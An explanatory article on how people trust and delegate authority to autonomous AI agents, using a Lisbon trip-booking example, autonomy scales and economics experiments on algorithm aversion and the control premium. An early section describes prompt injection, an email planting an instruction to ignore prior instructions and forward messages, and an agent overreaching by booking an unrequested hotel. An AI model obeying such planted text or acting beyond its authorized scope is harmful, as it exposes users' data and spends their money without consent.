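# Trust and delegation of authority to autonomous AI agents

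## What it means to give an AI agent authority

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running commands on a computer, sending messages, filling in forms or paying for things. An advisory system gives information or a recommendation and leaves the action to the person. A chatbot that lists flights to Lisbon is advisory. If the same language model can also open the airline's website and enter a card number, it is an agent, and somebody has to decide what it may do without asking. Delegation means giving an agent the authority to decide and act in a person's place, for one task or a class of tasks. The agent's scope is the set of actions the person has authorized.

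### How an agent works

The AI company Anthropic defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use to reach a goal, instead of following a fixed script. The model runs in a loop. It plans a step, carries it out with a tool, reads the result and adjusts the plan, repeating until it finishes the task or needs something from the user.

Suppose someone tells an AI agent, "Get me to the Lisbon meeting next week, and tell Marta when I arrive." The request doesn't include the date, so the agent searches the person's mail for the invitation and finds that the meeting is on Tuesday at ten. It then searches a flight site and finds two options, a refundable flight on Monday evening for €210 and a nonrefundable one at six on Tuesday morning for €140. The person hasn't said which they would prefer, so the agent must either choose or stop to ask. Suppose it chooses the Monday flight.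 When it enters the card details, it gets an error because the fare has risen to €235, and it has to decide whether the new price is acceptable. It pays, reads the confirmation, and writes to Marta that the person lands at nine on Monday night. The person could not have checked the full list of actions beforehand, because each step depended on the result of the previous one.

The Monday flight also requires a night in a hotel, which the person never mentioned. If the agent books a room anyway, it has acted outside its scope, which is overreach even if the person likes the room.

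Because results feed back into the loop, what the agent reads can change what it does. An email in that first search might contain planted instructions, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. Anthropic gives the example of a message that tells the agent to ignore its earlier instructions and forward the last ten emails to an outside address.

Anthropic breaks an agent down into four components. The model supplies the reasoning. The harness is the set of instructions and guardrails around the model, such as a rule to flag any expense over a hundred dollars. The tools are the services the model can use, such as mail, a calendar or a browser. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files and systems it can reach. The tools and environment largely determine what the agent can do, while the harness and the person's instructions determine what it is allowed to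 do. The two can differ a good deal, and an agent overreaches when it does something it can do but is not allowed to. For example, a mail connection that lets an agent find an invitation may well let it delete one too.

### Which agents people use in late 2026

The best-documented agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Cowork, write software and do office work on a computer. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of Codex usage data by OpenAI staff and paid contractors, found that the number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest outside the original audience of software developers. Developers were still the largest group in June, and knowledge workers made up about 20 percent of users, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). Knowledge workers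 mostly use the agent to produce reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts.

Chatting with AI remains far more common than delegating to it. Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese news item on OpenAI's September developer day, reports more than 35 million weekly users for Codex and ChatGPT Work combined, compared with more than 1.2 billion for ChatGPT, or about 3 for every 100. Delegation is also much more common at work than among consumers. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that in June around 17 percent of active OpenAI users at outside organizations used Codex, compared with fewer than 1 percent of active consumers.

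Agents that book and order for consumers are now built into products people already have. Rijo (2026), in *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*, lists restaurant reservations through Google's AI Mode, available in the United States since November 2025 and in Britain since April 2026, and table booking inside ChatGPT, available since August. However, Rijo also reports a June 2026 survey of 7,675 American adults in which only 8 percent used agents at all.

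A newer kind of agent has no single task to finish. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) announced agents that "can take on ongoing responsibilities". Authority over the Lisbon trip ends when the person gets home, but an agent that manages someone's travel in general keeps its authority until someone remembers to revoke it.

### The decisions, in order

A person who delegates makes a series of decisions, and most of them come before the agent has done anything.

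1. Whether to hand the task over. The traveller could book the flight personally, or ask for a shortlist and do the paying.
2. The scope. It might include reading mail, searching for flights and buying one ticket, and leave out hotels and seat upgrades. Much here depends on what a mistake would cost and whether anyone could undo it.
3. Standing rules, which allow, forbid or ask about a kind of action in advance. Anthropic's apps offer three such settings for an action: always allow, needs approval, and block. A user can let the agent read the calendar freely and still require approval before it sends anyone an invitation.
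4. Checkpoints, the planned points at which the agent stops so that the person can check its work. For the trip, the obvious place is after the comparison of flights and before the payment.
5. Answers to permission prompts. A permission prompt is a request, shown while the agent works, to allow or deny one action, such as paying €235 in place of €210.
6. Review afterwards. Is the ticket for the right Monday, and what exactly did Marta receive?
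7. How much freedom the agent gets next time.

Few people go through this list deliberately. Someone who clicks through a setup screen still gets a scope and a set of standing rules, but the product's designers chose them. The early decisions also determine how much work the later ones take. A standing price limit of €250 would have made the prompt about the fare unnecessary, and a checkpoint before payment would have brought up the hotel while the cheaper flight was still an option.

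### Trust and authority

In delegation, trust is a person's willingness to let the agent act unsupervised. Authority is what the person has allowed the agent to do, and how much of that it may do without asking. One often changes without the other.

People grant authority without trust when they are in a hurry or accept a default. A traveller rushing to catch a train approves an agent's payment without reading the amount. Someone else connects a whole mailbox because the setup screen offers no narrower option. The Axios reporter, who has covered cybersecurity for years, described being wary of giving agents access to files, browser and apps. Within a month of starting to use them, the reporter had agents filling out expense reports, triaging email and making hair appointments. The reporter may have stopped being wary, or may have stayed wary and chosen convenience anyway, but the permissions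 would be the same in both cases.

People also commonly trust an agent without giving it authority. An employee may be quite sure that the agent would choose a good flight but still have to book it by hand, because the employer's rules require a human to commit the money. Liability has the same effect. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) recommends close user control for work in which a lack of user involvement could raise accountability concerns and have legal consequences. A better agent does not remove these concerns, because they are about who answers for the action.

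Surveys measure something looser than either. In the one that Rijo reports, 40 percent of respondents would let an agent do at least one everyday task, while only 18 percent called agents a good idea and 41 percent were unsure. The 40 percent includes anyone who chose at least one task from a list, and 12 percent chose the most popular one, booking a restaurant. The respondents expressed something closer to a willingness to risk a minor task than to general trust in agents. Channel V Media, the public relations firm behind the survey, also sells help with how brands appear in AI answers, so it has an interest in a large headline number.

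Usage logs have a different limit, since they record only the authority people give an agent, not whether they trust it. Someone who switches on auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, may trust the agent or may be impatient.

### Five levels of autonomy

An agent with a given scope can still use it more or less independently. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they name each of their five levels after the role that is left for the user. Applied to the Lisbon trip, the levels look like this:

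| Level and user's role | How the trip gets arranged | Control the user must have | Example systems, as of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The person plans the trip and searches for flights; the agent summarizes fare rules or drafts the note to Marta on request | Ownership of the plan; nothing happens unless the user invokes or approves it | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| 2. Collaborator | They split the work: the agent looks for flights while the person writes to Marta, and either can take over from the other | Handover in both directions; a shared view of progress | OpenAI's Operator (a web-browsing agent) |
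| 3. Consultant | The agent runs the task and asks whether the person would rather travel the evening before or early the same day | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent |
| 4. Approver | The agent chooses the Monday flight and asks only for permission to pay | Approval of consequential actions; conditions the user can set | Devin (a software engineering agent), Manus |
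| 5. Observer | The agent books and writes to Marta; the person can read the log | An emergency off-switch | Voyager and The AI Scientist (research systems) |

The distinction between the consultant and the approver is the easiest to miss, because in both cases the agent does most of the work and sometimes asks the user a question. In Feng and colleagues' example, an agent is writing a report on the economic impact of generative AI. At level 3, it may ask the user what the report most needs to provide. At level 4, it has already chosen a casual document in bullet points and asks the user to confirm this. The second question is quicker to answer but leaves much less of the decision to the user.

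They do not treat higher-level agents as better. Level 1 suits high-stakes work that needs expertise, and level 2 suits people who want to keep or build a skill. Level 4 suits tasks with many small decisions where errors do little harm. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, because small errors compound over many steps and the user can correct course only by shutting everything down. They allow exceptions for closed environments such as simulations, and for material so complex that human intervention would make the result worse.

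Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They also separate autonomy from the range of tools available to the agent. An agent that can only use a calculator, but runs all day in the background without supervision, has high autonomy but very little power. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) builds a similar separation into an authorization scheme, which sets permission to take part in an action separately from the degree of independence. At the scheme's top level, the agent may also pass bounded authority on to subordinate agents, a power that the five user roles do not single out.

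Feng and colleagues write for developers, who decide what an agent's design makes possible. The user then chooses within that range, and can make a level mean less than it appears to. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss risk, noting that if a level 4 agent needs only a simple approval to do what a level 5 agent does alone, the two carry similar risks.

Measuring an agent's level of autonomy is harder than defining it. Feng and colleagues propose running the agent on a set of test tasks without help and rating it level 5 if it reaches a chosen success threshold. If it falls short, a standby user gives approvals and rejections, then consultation, and so on down the scale until the agent passes. The rating is based on the least user involvement the agent needed to pass. This method is hard to reconcile with the claim that autonomy is independent of capability. An agent that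 performs poorly but was built to run alone would need a lot of help to pass and would get a low rating, although nothing in its design makes it wait for a user.

Scales also differ in whose role their labels describe. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several, including one by Morris and colleagues in which a "consultant" is an AI that a human calls on for substantive help. For Feng and colleagues, the consultant is a human whom the agent calls on.

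Graded scales of this kind are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the five levels to sort organizations' in-house agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, added that the right level depends on the function, so one system can have different levels for acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. The Lisbon agent could search mail and compare fares without involving anyone, consult the traveller on which flight to take, and wait for approval before paying.

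## How trusting an agent to act differs from trusting advice

A system that recommends the Monday flight to Lisbon and an agent that buys it may run on the same model and reach the same conclusion. If the flight is a bad choice, the traveller can ignore the recommendation, but the agent has already bought the ticket. In *Assistant or Actor?*, a study of students using the OpenClaw agent, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) point out that most research on trust in AI concerns systems that recommend or inform. Only some of that research applies to systems that act.

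### What changes when the system acts

People have time to check a system's advice before it has any effect. A traveller can look up a recommended airline or ask a colleague, and a bad recommendation does no harm until somebody follows it. When an agent acts, there is no such delay. Checkpoints and permission prompts restore it, but only where somebody thought to add them.

The interval between receiving advice and acting on it helps only people who use it. *We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2020), a review of 118 experimental studies of how people interact with automated systems, describes many cases of automation bias, in which people rely on a decision aid when they should overrule it. Physicians reading heart tracings made less accurate decisions when the computer's advice was wrong. Specialists reading mammograms missed cancers that the detection software had failed to mark. These people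 had the final say, but someone who accepts whatever the system recommends has in practice delegated the decision, perhaps without meaning to.

Advice also tends to concern one decision, whereas an agent makes many in a row. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 0.95, and a task takes 20 steps that must all go right. If the errors are independent, the agent has a 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, chance of completing the task correctly. To raise that chance to 95 percent, it would need to be about 99.7 percent accurate at each step. The same model would seem dependable as an adviser, because someone asking it one question at a time would get 19 good answers out of 20 and might well spot the bad one.

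This calculation describes real agents only roughly. An agent can sometimes recover from a failed step by reading the error message and trying again, which improves its odds. But one mistake can also ruin every later step that depends on it. If the agent misreads the date in the Lisbon invitation, it will book the wrong flight and send Marta the wrong arrival time, even if it makes no other mistake. A person who checks every step and catches half the errors in time to fix them would raise the chance of success in the example from 0.36 to about 0.60.

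A person who accepts advice knows what they are accepting, whereas a person who delegates agrees to decisions that nobody has made yet. When the traveller asked the agent to arrange the trip, nobody had considered what to do if the fare rose. The traveller has to judge how the agent will behave in new situations, and its past record helps only as far as those situations resemble earlier ones.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve (2026)* notes that handing over an activity may reduce the value people get from it, even if the system completes the task. Someone who enjoys planning trips can take advice and still plan the trip, but may lose some of that enjoyment if an agent plans it for them.

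### Whether it was right and whether it was authorized

A person taking advice mainly has to ask whether it is right, but when an agent acts for them, they also have to ask whether they authorized the action. An influential model by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman divides trust into beliefs about another party's ability (competence at the task), benevolence (goodwill towards the person who trusts) and integrity (adherence to principles that person accepts). Pochampally and colleagues relate the two questions to this model, treating the quality of an agent's output as a matter of ability and its respect for the limits of its authority as a matter of integrity.

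An agent can be competent at a task and still exceed its authority, as when it books a pleasant hotel room that nobody asked for. It can also stay within its authority and fail at the task, for example by keeping to the budget but buying a ticket for the wrong Monday. A good record on accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an agent will respect its limits. A hundred accurate fare comparisons show that it can compare fares, but they give little information about whether it would spend money without asking, since it never had the chance.

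The comparison with human integrity is imperfect. A person of integrity knows the limits and chooses to respect them. An agent may overreach because it misread the instruction, which is closer to a failure of ability. Its user often can't tell whether it misread a limit or knowingly exceeded it. The difference matters because a clearer instruction may fix a misreading but will not stop an agent that understood the limit.

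### Measuring reliance on advice

In the usual experiment on advice, a person makes an estimate, sees some advice and then makes a final estimate. Researchers calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds, sees an algorithm's estimate of 163 and settles on 152. They have moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, so the weight they gave the advice is 9 ÷ 20, or 0.45. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. Researchers commonly change values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The measure is undefined when the first guess equals the advice.

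When advice comes from one randomly chosen person, people are generally most accurate if they average it with their own estimate, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. They usually move only 30 to 35 percent of the way toward it.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) used this measure to test whether people discount advice more when it comes from a machine. Everyone judging the same item saw the same advice, an average of many earlier participants' estimates. The researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people, and both descriptions were true.

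In each experiment, participants relied more on advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. In the photograph task, 202 participants gave advice an average weight of 0.45 when it was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to other people. The weights were 0.37 and 0.21 when 215 participants forecast the positions of songs on the Billboard chart, and 0.38 and 0.26 when 286 participants predicted how attractive one stranger would find another. The researchers called this preference algorithm appreciation. They also asked 119 academics to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the academics expected participants to rely more on advice from other people.

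These participants still gave more weight to their own guesses than to the advice. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that the algorithm's advice was based on 314 people's estimates. One more guess adds almost nothing to an average of that size, so participants should have adopted the advice almost entirely, but they gave it an average weight of 0.34. Experts were even less receptive. A group of 70 American national security professionals heavily discounted advice from any source, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of lay people who got the same algorithmic advice.

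### Measuring delegation

Experimenters measure delegation by asking people to commit to a system's decision before they know what it will be. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of this kind. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and forecast how well real MBA students had done. A statistical model built from the same kind of data also made forecasts. Participants could earn a dollar for each of ten forecasts that fell within five percentiles of the truth. They had to decide beforehand whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten, and they could not overrule the model on a forecast that looked odd.

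Before choosing, one group of participants saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results. A second group made 15 forecasts and saw how they had done, a third saw both sets of results, and a control group saw neither. Choosing the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not.

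Dietvorst and colleagues found the same thing in two studies, of 410 and 1,036 online participants, that asked people to rank American states by airline passengers, even though people's errors in this task were nearly twice as large as the model's. The result also held when 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's, so reluctance to give up one's own judgement was not the only cause. Across the five studies, 83 percent of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts watched the model do better, yet they were still among the least likely to choose it.

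The reason seems to be how people react to mistakes. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Participants who had seen their own, larger errors were not significantly less confident in themselves.

The effect was not always large. In the study with 1,036 participants, some people thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction. Among them, 63 percent of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55 percent of those who had. In the smaller airline study, the drop was not statistically significant among participants who had seen the model outperform them.

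Betting on a model resembles delegating to an agent in that the person is bound by a decision they haven't seen. It is otherwise much simpler, because the model only produced one number per student or state and had no opportunity to overreach. These experiments measure trust in ability under a binding commitment and have little bearing on whether people expect a system to stay within its limits.

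### Why the two results seem to conflict

In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, most people were willing to be bound by an algorithm they had not seen fail. The experiment used the airline task and the binding choice from Dietvorst and colleagues and gave its 403 participants no information about past performance. Sixty-six percent tied their pay to the algorithm when the alternative was their own estimate, and 88 percent did when it was another participant's. These results count against the idea that the papers' findings differ only because people like algorithmic advice but dislike handing over the decision.

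| Experiment | What participants did | Alternative to the algorithm | Had they seen it err? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, first MBA study | Chose whose forecasts would set their pay | Their own forecasts | Two of the four groups had | Those who had were less likely to choose the model |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, last MBA study | Chose whose forecasts would set their pay | Another participant's forecasts | Two of the four groups had | Those who had were less likely to choose the model |
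| Logg and colleagues, photograph task | Revised an estimate after advice | The same advice, attributed to people | No | Weight of 0.45 for the algorithm, 0.30 for people |
| Logg and colleagues, airline task | Chose whose estimate would set their pay | Their own estimate | No | 66 percent chose the algorithm |
| Logg and colleagues, airline task | Chose whose estimate would set their pay | Another participant's estimate | No | 88 percent chose the algorithm |

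Seeing the model err explains the drop better than the binding choice does. Everyone in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues faced a binding choice, and only their experience beforehand varied, so the binding choice cannot explain the drop. Participants who had not seen the model err either preferred it or, in the airline task, were about evenly split. That is a weaker preference than the 66 percent found with the same task, so the 66 percent does not hold in general. Mistakes also reduce reliance on advice. Chugunova and Sele describe an experiment in which people who received bad advice cut their use of automated advice more than their use of human advice.

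Whether people rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. In one experiment, 88 percent of participants chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66 percent chose it over their own. Logg and colleagues attribute this gap to overconfidence, because participants had more confidence in their own estimates than in another participant's. But on average they had even more confidence in the algorithm, and a third still chose their own estimates. Some may simply have wanted to decide for themselves. Other experiments measure this preference as a control premium, the expected earnings people give up to keep a decision.

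The two measures can classify the same person differently. Someone who thinks their own guess is slightly better than an algorithm's and much better than a stranger's might give the algorithm a weight of 0.45 and the stranger 0.30, which counts as appreciation. But they would be classified as averse if they had to choose one estimate, because they would choose their own.

Timing could have the opposite effect. In the advice experiments, people had already made a first guess and may have been reluctant to abandon it. In the airline task, people chose before making any estimate, so they had no guess to defend.

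The difference in task may therefore explain part of the difference in results, but these two papers cannot show how much. A cleaner test would show all participants the same errors, then randomly assign each person to receive the model's output as advice or to be bound by it. For people who use agents, the finding about errors probably matters more, because anyone who uses one for long will see it make mistakes.

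### Advisory and performative algorithms

*Why Are We Averse Towards Algorithms?* (Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl, 2020) reviews 84 experiments from 29 publications. It reports more aversion to performative algorithms, which decide or act on their own, than to advisory ones. This supports the idea that people object to giving up authority as such. However, the experiments also differed in other ways that the review found to matter, including the algorithm's performance and the expertise of the human alternative. The result is therefore weaker evidence than a single experiment that changes only the algorithm's role.

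The review treated aversion as a biased assessment, which implies that the person is making a mistake. Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl (2024), in *An Integrative Perspective on Algorithm Aversion and Appreciation in Decision-Making*, define it more neutrally as a preference for humans over algorithms. Their definition suits agents better, because a person may have good reasons to keep a decision that an agent would make more accurately, such as being accountable for it at work. They also sort experiments by whether people are evaluating algorithms, human advisers, their own judgement or some combination of these. Under this scheme, the photograph task and the first MBA study measure different things, so there is no reason to expect the same result from both.

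Chugunova and Sele hypothesize, based on relatively few studies, that people welcome automated advice as long as they have, or feel that they have, the final say. In one study they cite, resistance to medical AI disappeared when the researchers described the system as supporting a doctor instead of replacing one. In another, people were more willing to use a forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

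Some arrangements fall between advice and full delegation, and experimenters can vary them directly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency (2025)* offers people a model's forecast of bicycle numbers under one of three conditions. The first group can change the forecast as much as they like, which makes it advice. The second group can either use the model and adjust its forecast by up to 50 bikes, or decline it and forecast alone. The third group must either accept the forecast unchanged or forecast alone. An agent that lets its user edit a message before it goes out is roughly like the second condition.

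### Direct comparisons with current AI systems

Few experiments compare advice and delegation directly, and fewer still use language models. *Choose Your Agent (2026)* cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 experiments on people working with AI, few of which involved structured delegation of decision authority. *Choose Your Agent* compares an AI adviser, a coach and a delegate in a negotiation among several parties, where people can choose whether to cede control. In a negotiation, unlike in an estimation task, other people respond to what the agent does. A person can discard an adviser's poor suggestion before anyone else hears it, but if a delegate makes a poor offer, the other parties may hold the person to it.

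*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons (2026)* has people choose among AI advisers to get advice from, and choose again for hypothetical tasks in which the AI would consult with them, draft something or act on their behalf. It examines whether people care more that an adviser reaches the same decisions as they do or that it reasons the way they do. There is some reason to want different things from an adviser and an agent, because an adviser that disagrees can bring up an option the person had missed, whereas an agent that disagrees may act on its own view. But since the tasks are hypothetical, the choices are closer to survey answers than to real decisions about, for example, one's own bank account.

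*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* also relies on stated preferences. For each scenario in its survey, respondents rate their trust in an AI agent, a human worker and a team of both, and say how far the AI should lead. This comparison is more useful than a general question about trusting AI, but it cannot show what respondents would actually let an agent do.

The word "delegation" can mislead because it is sometimes applied to taking advice. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction (2026)* defines it as transferring decision authority to the system, but counts accepting an AI's proposed answer or suggested line of code as delegation. In both cases the person can read the output before accepting it, so the output is advice. Acceptance rates in such cases show how often people take suggestions they could have checked. A programmer who accepts nine suggestions out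 of ten may still refuse to let the same model edit the code without review.

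## Experiments on whether people hand a decision over

Economists were running experiments on delegation well before AI agents existed. In the usual version, a participant either makes a choice or lets another person or a computer program make it, and the result affects only the participant's pay. The researchers know whether keeping or delegating the choice earns more on average, so they can count how often people keep a decision when delegating it would earn them more.

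### The keep-or-delegate design

The participant starts with a task that pays for correct answers, such as a quiz, and either learns their success rate from practice or estimates it. The researchers then offer a delegate, usually stating its success rate and any fee. The participant can keep the decision or hand it over, but cannot take it back after handing it over.

The benchmark is whichever option has the higher expected earnings. Suppose a correct answer pays 10, and the participant succeeds 60 percent of the time and the delegate 70 percent. Keeping the decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average and delegating is worth 7, so keeping it costs 1. Someone who knows these rates and keeps the decision anyway has a control premium of at least 1. To measure the full premium, researchers vary the delegate's success rate and look for the point at which the participant switches:

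control premium = prize × (delegate's success rate at the switching point − participant's own success rate)

A participant who keeps the decision until the delegate's success rate reaches 80 percent has a premium of 10 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 2.

The result of this formula depends heavily on whether it uses the participant's actual success rate or the rate they believe they have. Someone who succeeds 60 percent of the time but believes it is 75 percent will compare 7.5 with 7 and keep the decision. They earn 1 less on average than if they had delegated, but they aren't knowingly paying for control. The better experiments therefore calculate the premium from participants' stated beliefs about their own success.

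### How much people give up to decide for themselves

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had participants choose between two bets. One paid if they later answered a quiz question correctly, and the other paid if a partner correctly answered a different question. Going by the participants' own estimates of the odds, people who cared only about money would have bet on themselves in 56.4 percent of the decisions. The participants did so in 64.9 percent, and the average participant was willing to sacrifice 8 to 15 percent of the expected earnings from the bets.

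A working paper version, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), reports a smaller gap but gives more detail about its causes. Each bet paid $20. In the three main conditions, participants bet on themselves 59.9 percent of the time. They would have done so 56.3 percent of the time if they had followed their own estimates, and 50 percent if those estimates had been accurate. Overconfidence therefore explains about two thirds of the excess over 50 percent, and the preference for control explains the rest. The preference showed mostly when the two estimates were within ten percentage points of each other. In those cases people bet on themselves 65.8 percent of the time, against a predicted 53.8 percent. When the estimates were more than 20 points apart, almost everyone chose the bet they had rated more likely to win.

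Individuals also differed a lot. Of 84 participants, 69 behaved as if they had a fixed price for control. That price, calculated by the more cautious of two methods, was zero for 45 of them, positive for 18 and negative for 6, who gave up money to avoid depending on themselves. Most of the people with a price of zero who faced a tie still bet on themselves every time, so control seems to have been little more than a tie-breaker for them.

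Participants answered their own quiz questions whichever bet they chose, so betting on the partner did not hand over any decision. The experiment measured whether people preferred to be paid for their own performance, which may not be the same as wanting to make their own decisions.

In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) let 50 participants hand decisions over to algorithms. The participants chose between pairs of abstract shapes. On gain trials, the right shape earned £10 and the wrong one nothing. On loss trials, the wrong shape lost £10. No rule connected the shapes to the outcomes, so everybody was right half the time, and keeping the decision on a gain trial was worth £5 on average. After 120 practice trials, participants saw a different algorithm on each trial, with its success rate and fee, and could let it choose for them. Delegating was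 the better option on half of these trials.

Participants delegated about 29 percent of the decisions. On gain trials, they kept 47 percent of the decisions they should have delegated and delegated only 5 percent of those they should have kept. On average, they didn't delegate until the algorithm's choice was worth £8.15 to them, which implies a control premium (the extra value they required to give up control) of £3.15. They believed they were right about 57 percent of the time, and correcting for this lowered the premium to £2.50. The corrected premium for loss trials was £3.53.

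A premium of £2.50 on a decision worth £5 is far larger than the 8 to 15 percent in the quiz experiment. I would be cautious about this figure because participants estimated their accuracy only once, at the end, as an average over all the shapes. Someone with a strong hunch about one pair would appear to be paying for control when they thought they knew the answer. The instructions asked people to look for rules, if there were any, which may have encouraged hunches. Participants' actual losses were also smaller, at £0.71 per gain trial.

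Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that people knew they were paying for control, because their estimates of how well they had delegated were about right on average. This is fairly weak evidence, because a person can correctly estimate that they made the best choice three times out of four without realizing that nearly all their mistakes were in the same direction.

### Measuring the premium without asking about beliefs

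*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) reports an experiment that does not rely on stated beliefs. A "principal" can run a project or pass it to an "agent", who is another participant. Whoever runs the project chooses between two versions of it and pays for effort, which sets the probability of success. The outcome affects both people's earnings, so the decision is not purely about one's own money, but the method accounts for this.

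In one round, success paid the principal 220 points under the principal's preferred version and 190 under the agent's. Failure paid 100. A principal acting alone did best by buying a 60 percent chance of success for 36 points, which left an average of 136. If an agent bought a 40 percent chance at their own expense, the principal would also average 136 points (0.4 × 190 + 0.6 × 100). A principal interested only in expected earnings should therefore have delegated to any agent willing to buy at least a 40 percent chance.

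The principal named the minimum before knowing what the agent had chosen. A principal who demanded 60 percent would turn down offers worth almost 154 points to keep a project worth 136. That choice might reflect a liking for control, but it could also reflect an attitude to risk or to the agent's earnings.

To separate these, the researchers later showed each principal the two gambles that their own choices implied, one from running the project and one from delegating it at the minimum they had set, without saying where the gambles came from. For each gamble, the principal stated the smallest certain payment they would accept instead. A principal who cared only about outcomes would have set the minimum so that the two gambles were worth the same to them. On average, principals valued the delegation gamble 16.7 percent more. Neither gamble involved giving up a decision, so the difference reflected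 the extra that principals had demanded for delegating.

This is the most convincing of the three measurements, because the same person values both gambles, so any attitude to risk or to the other person's earnings affects both valuations. The premium was positive in all ten versions of the game, which had different payoffs, and an earlier experiment by Herz with 36 principals and other payoffs found a premium of 14.2 percent. When Bartling and colleagues doubled all the payoffs, the premium roughly doubled, so it is not a small fixed sum that would be negligible in an important decision.

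About 16 percent of principals, however, valued the gambles the other way round. *Choosing (not) to choose*, by Freundt, Herz and Kopp, used another method and also found that most participants valued making their own choices, while a substantial minority disliked it.

### Handing the decision to an AI or to a person

In three studies, Candrian and Scherer (2022, *Rise of the machines*) found that people preferred delegating to an AI over delegating to a human, especially when the decision could lead to losses. Transparency about how the delegate reached its decisions increased delegation to humans but not to AI.

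More recent work supports this. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two paid experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which each participant could delegate to an AI and, separately, to a human. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but they delegated more to the AI than to the human. The researchers suggest that apparent aversion to algorithms may largely be a wish to decide for oneself.

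Their design partly supports that interpretation. If distrust of machines were the main obstacle, people should have delegated more to the human than to the AI. But the comparison cannot show that people were reluctant for the same reason in both cases. Someone might hold back from the human for fear of being overruled and from the AI because they doubt its accuracy.

The preference for an AI delegate also appears when the decision affects other people. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) reports it among lenders, and Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, found it for moral decisions in experiments with 5,639 participants. None of these studies exactly replicates another. They all find a preference in the same direction across quite different tasks, but that doesn't establish how large it is.

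Not every experiment finds under-delegation. TWI Kreuzlingen's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* describes an experiment, run with Suraci, Cubitt and Starmer, in which participants could let an algorithm choose between lotteries for them. Most were happy from the start to delegate to an algorithm that always picked the lottery with the highest expected value. Noticeably fewer delegated to one that estimated from their past choices what they would have picked. After a lottery paid nothing, people became more likely to abandon the algorithm that imitated them, but not the one that maximized expected value.

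Perhaps people find it easier to give up a decision when they can state the delegate's rule and agree with it beforehand. If so, they may be less willing to delegate to AI agents, which often have to guess what people prefer. An agent asked to find a "good" flight to Lisbon, for example, is closer to the imitating algorithm.

People can also have a sound reason to make such decisions themselves. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models a person who can act on what they already know, gather more information first, or delegate to a generative AI. In this model, the more unusual a person's preferences are, the less likely they are to gain from delegating. A person with unusual tastes who books their own hotel may therefore be maximizing their own satisfaction, with no control premium involved. The quiz and shapes tasks avoid this complication because everyone prefers more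 money.

### Delegating the wrong cases

People can be willing to delegate and still do it badly. In the two main studies of *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) had 902 participants sort photographs of everyday objects and animals into ten categories. In one condition, participants could classify a photograph themselves or pass it to an image-recognition system. In another, the system went first and passed photographs to the person.

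A good rule for such a task is to keep the cases you are sure of and delegate the rest. Delegating a photograph you would have got wrong cannot lower the joint score, however poor the delegate is. But the rule works only if you can tell which cases you are likely to get right, an ability that Fügener and colleagues call metaknowledge.

Suppose the system classifies 75 of 100 photographs correctly and a person would get 65. The person keeps 40 they feel sure of and delegates the other 60, of which the system gets 45 right. If the person gets 38 of their 40 right, the joint score is 83, which is better than either could do alone. If their confidence is unrelated to their accuracy, they will get only 26 of the 40 right, and the joint score of 71 is lower than the 75 they would get by delegating everything.

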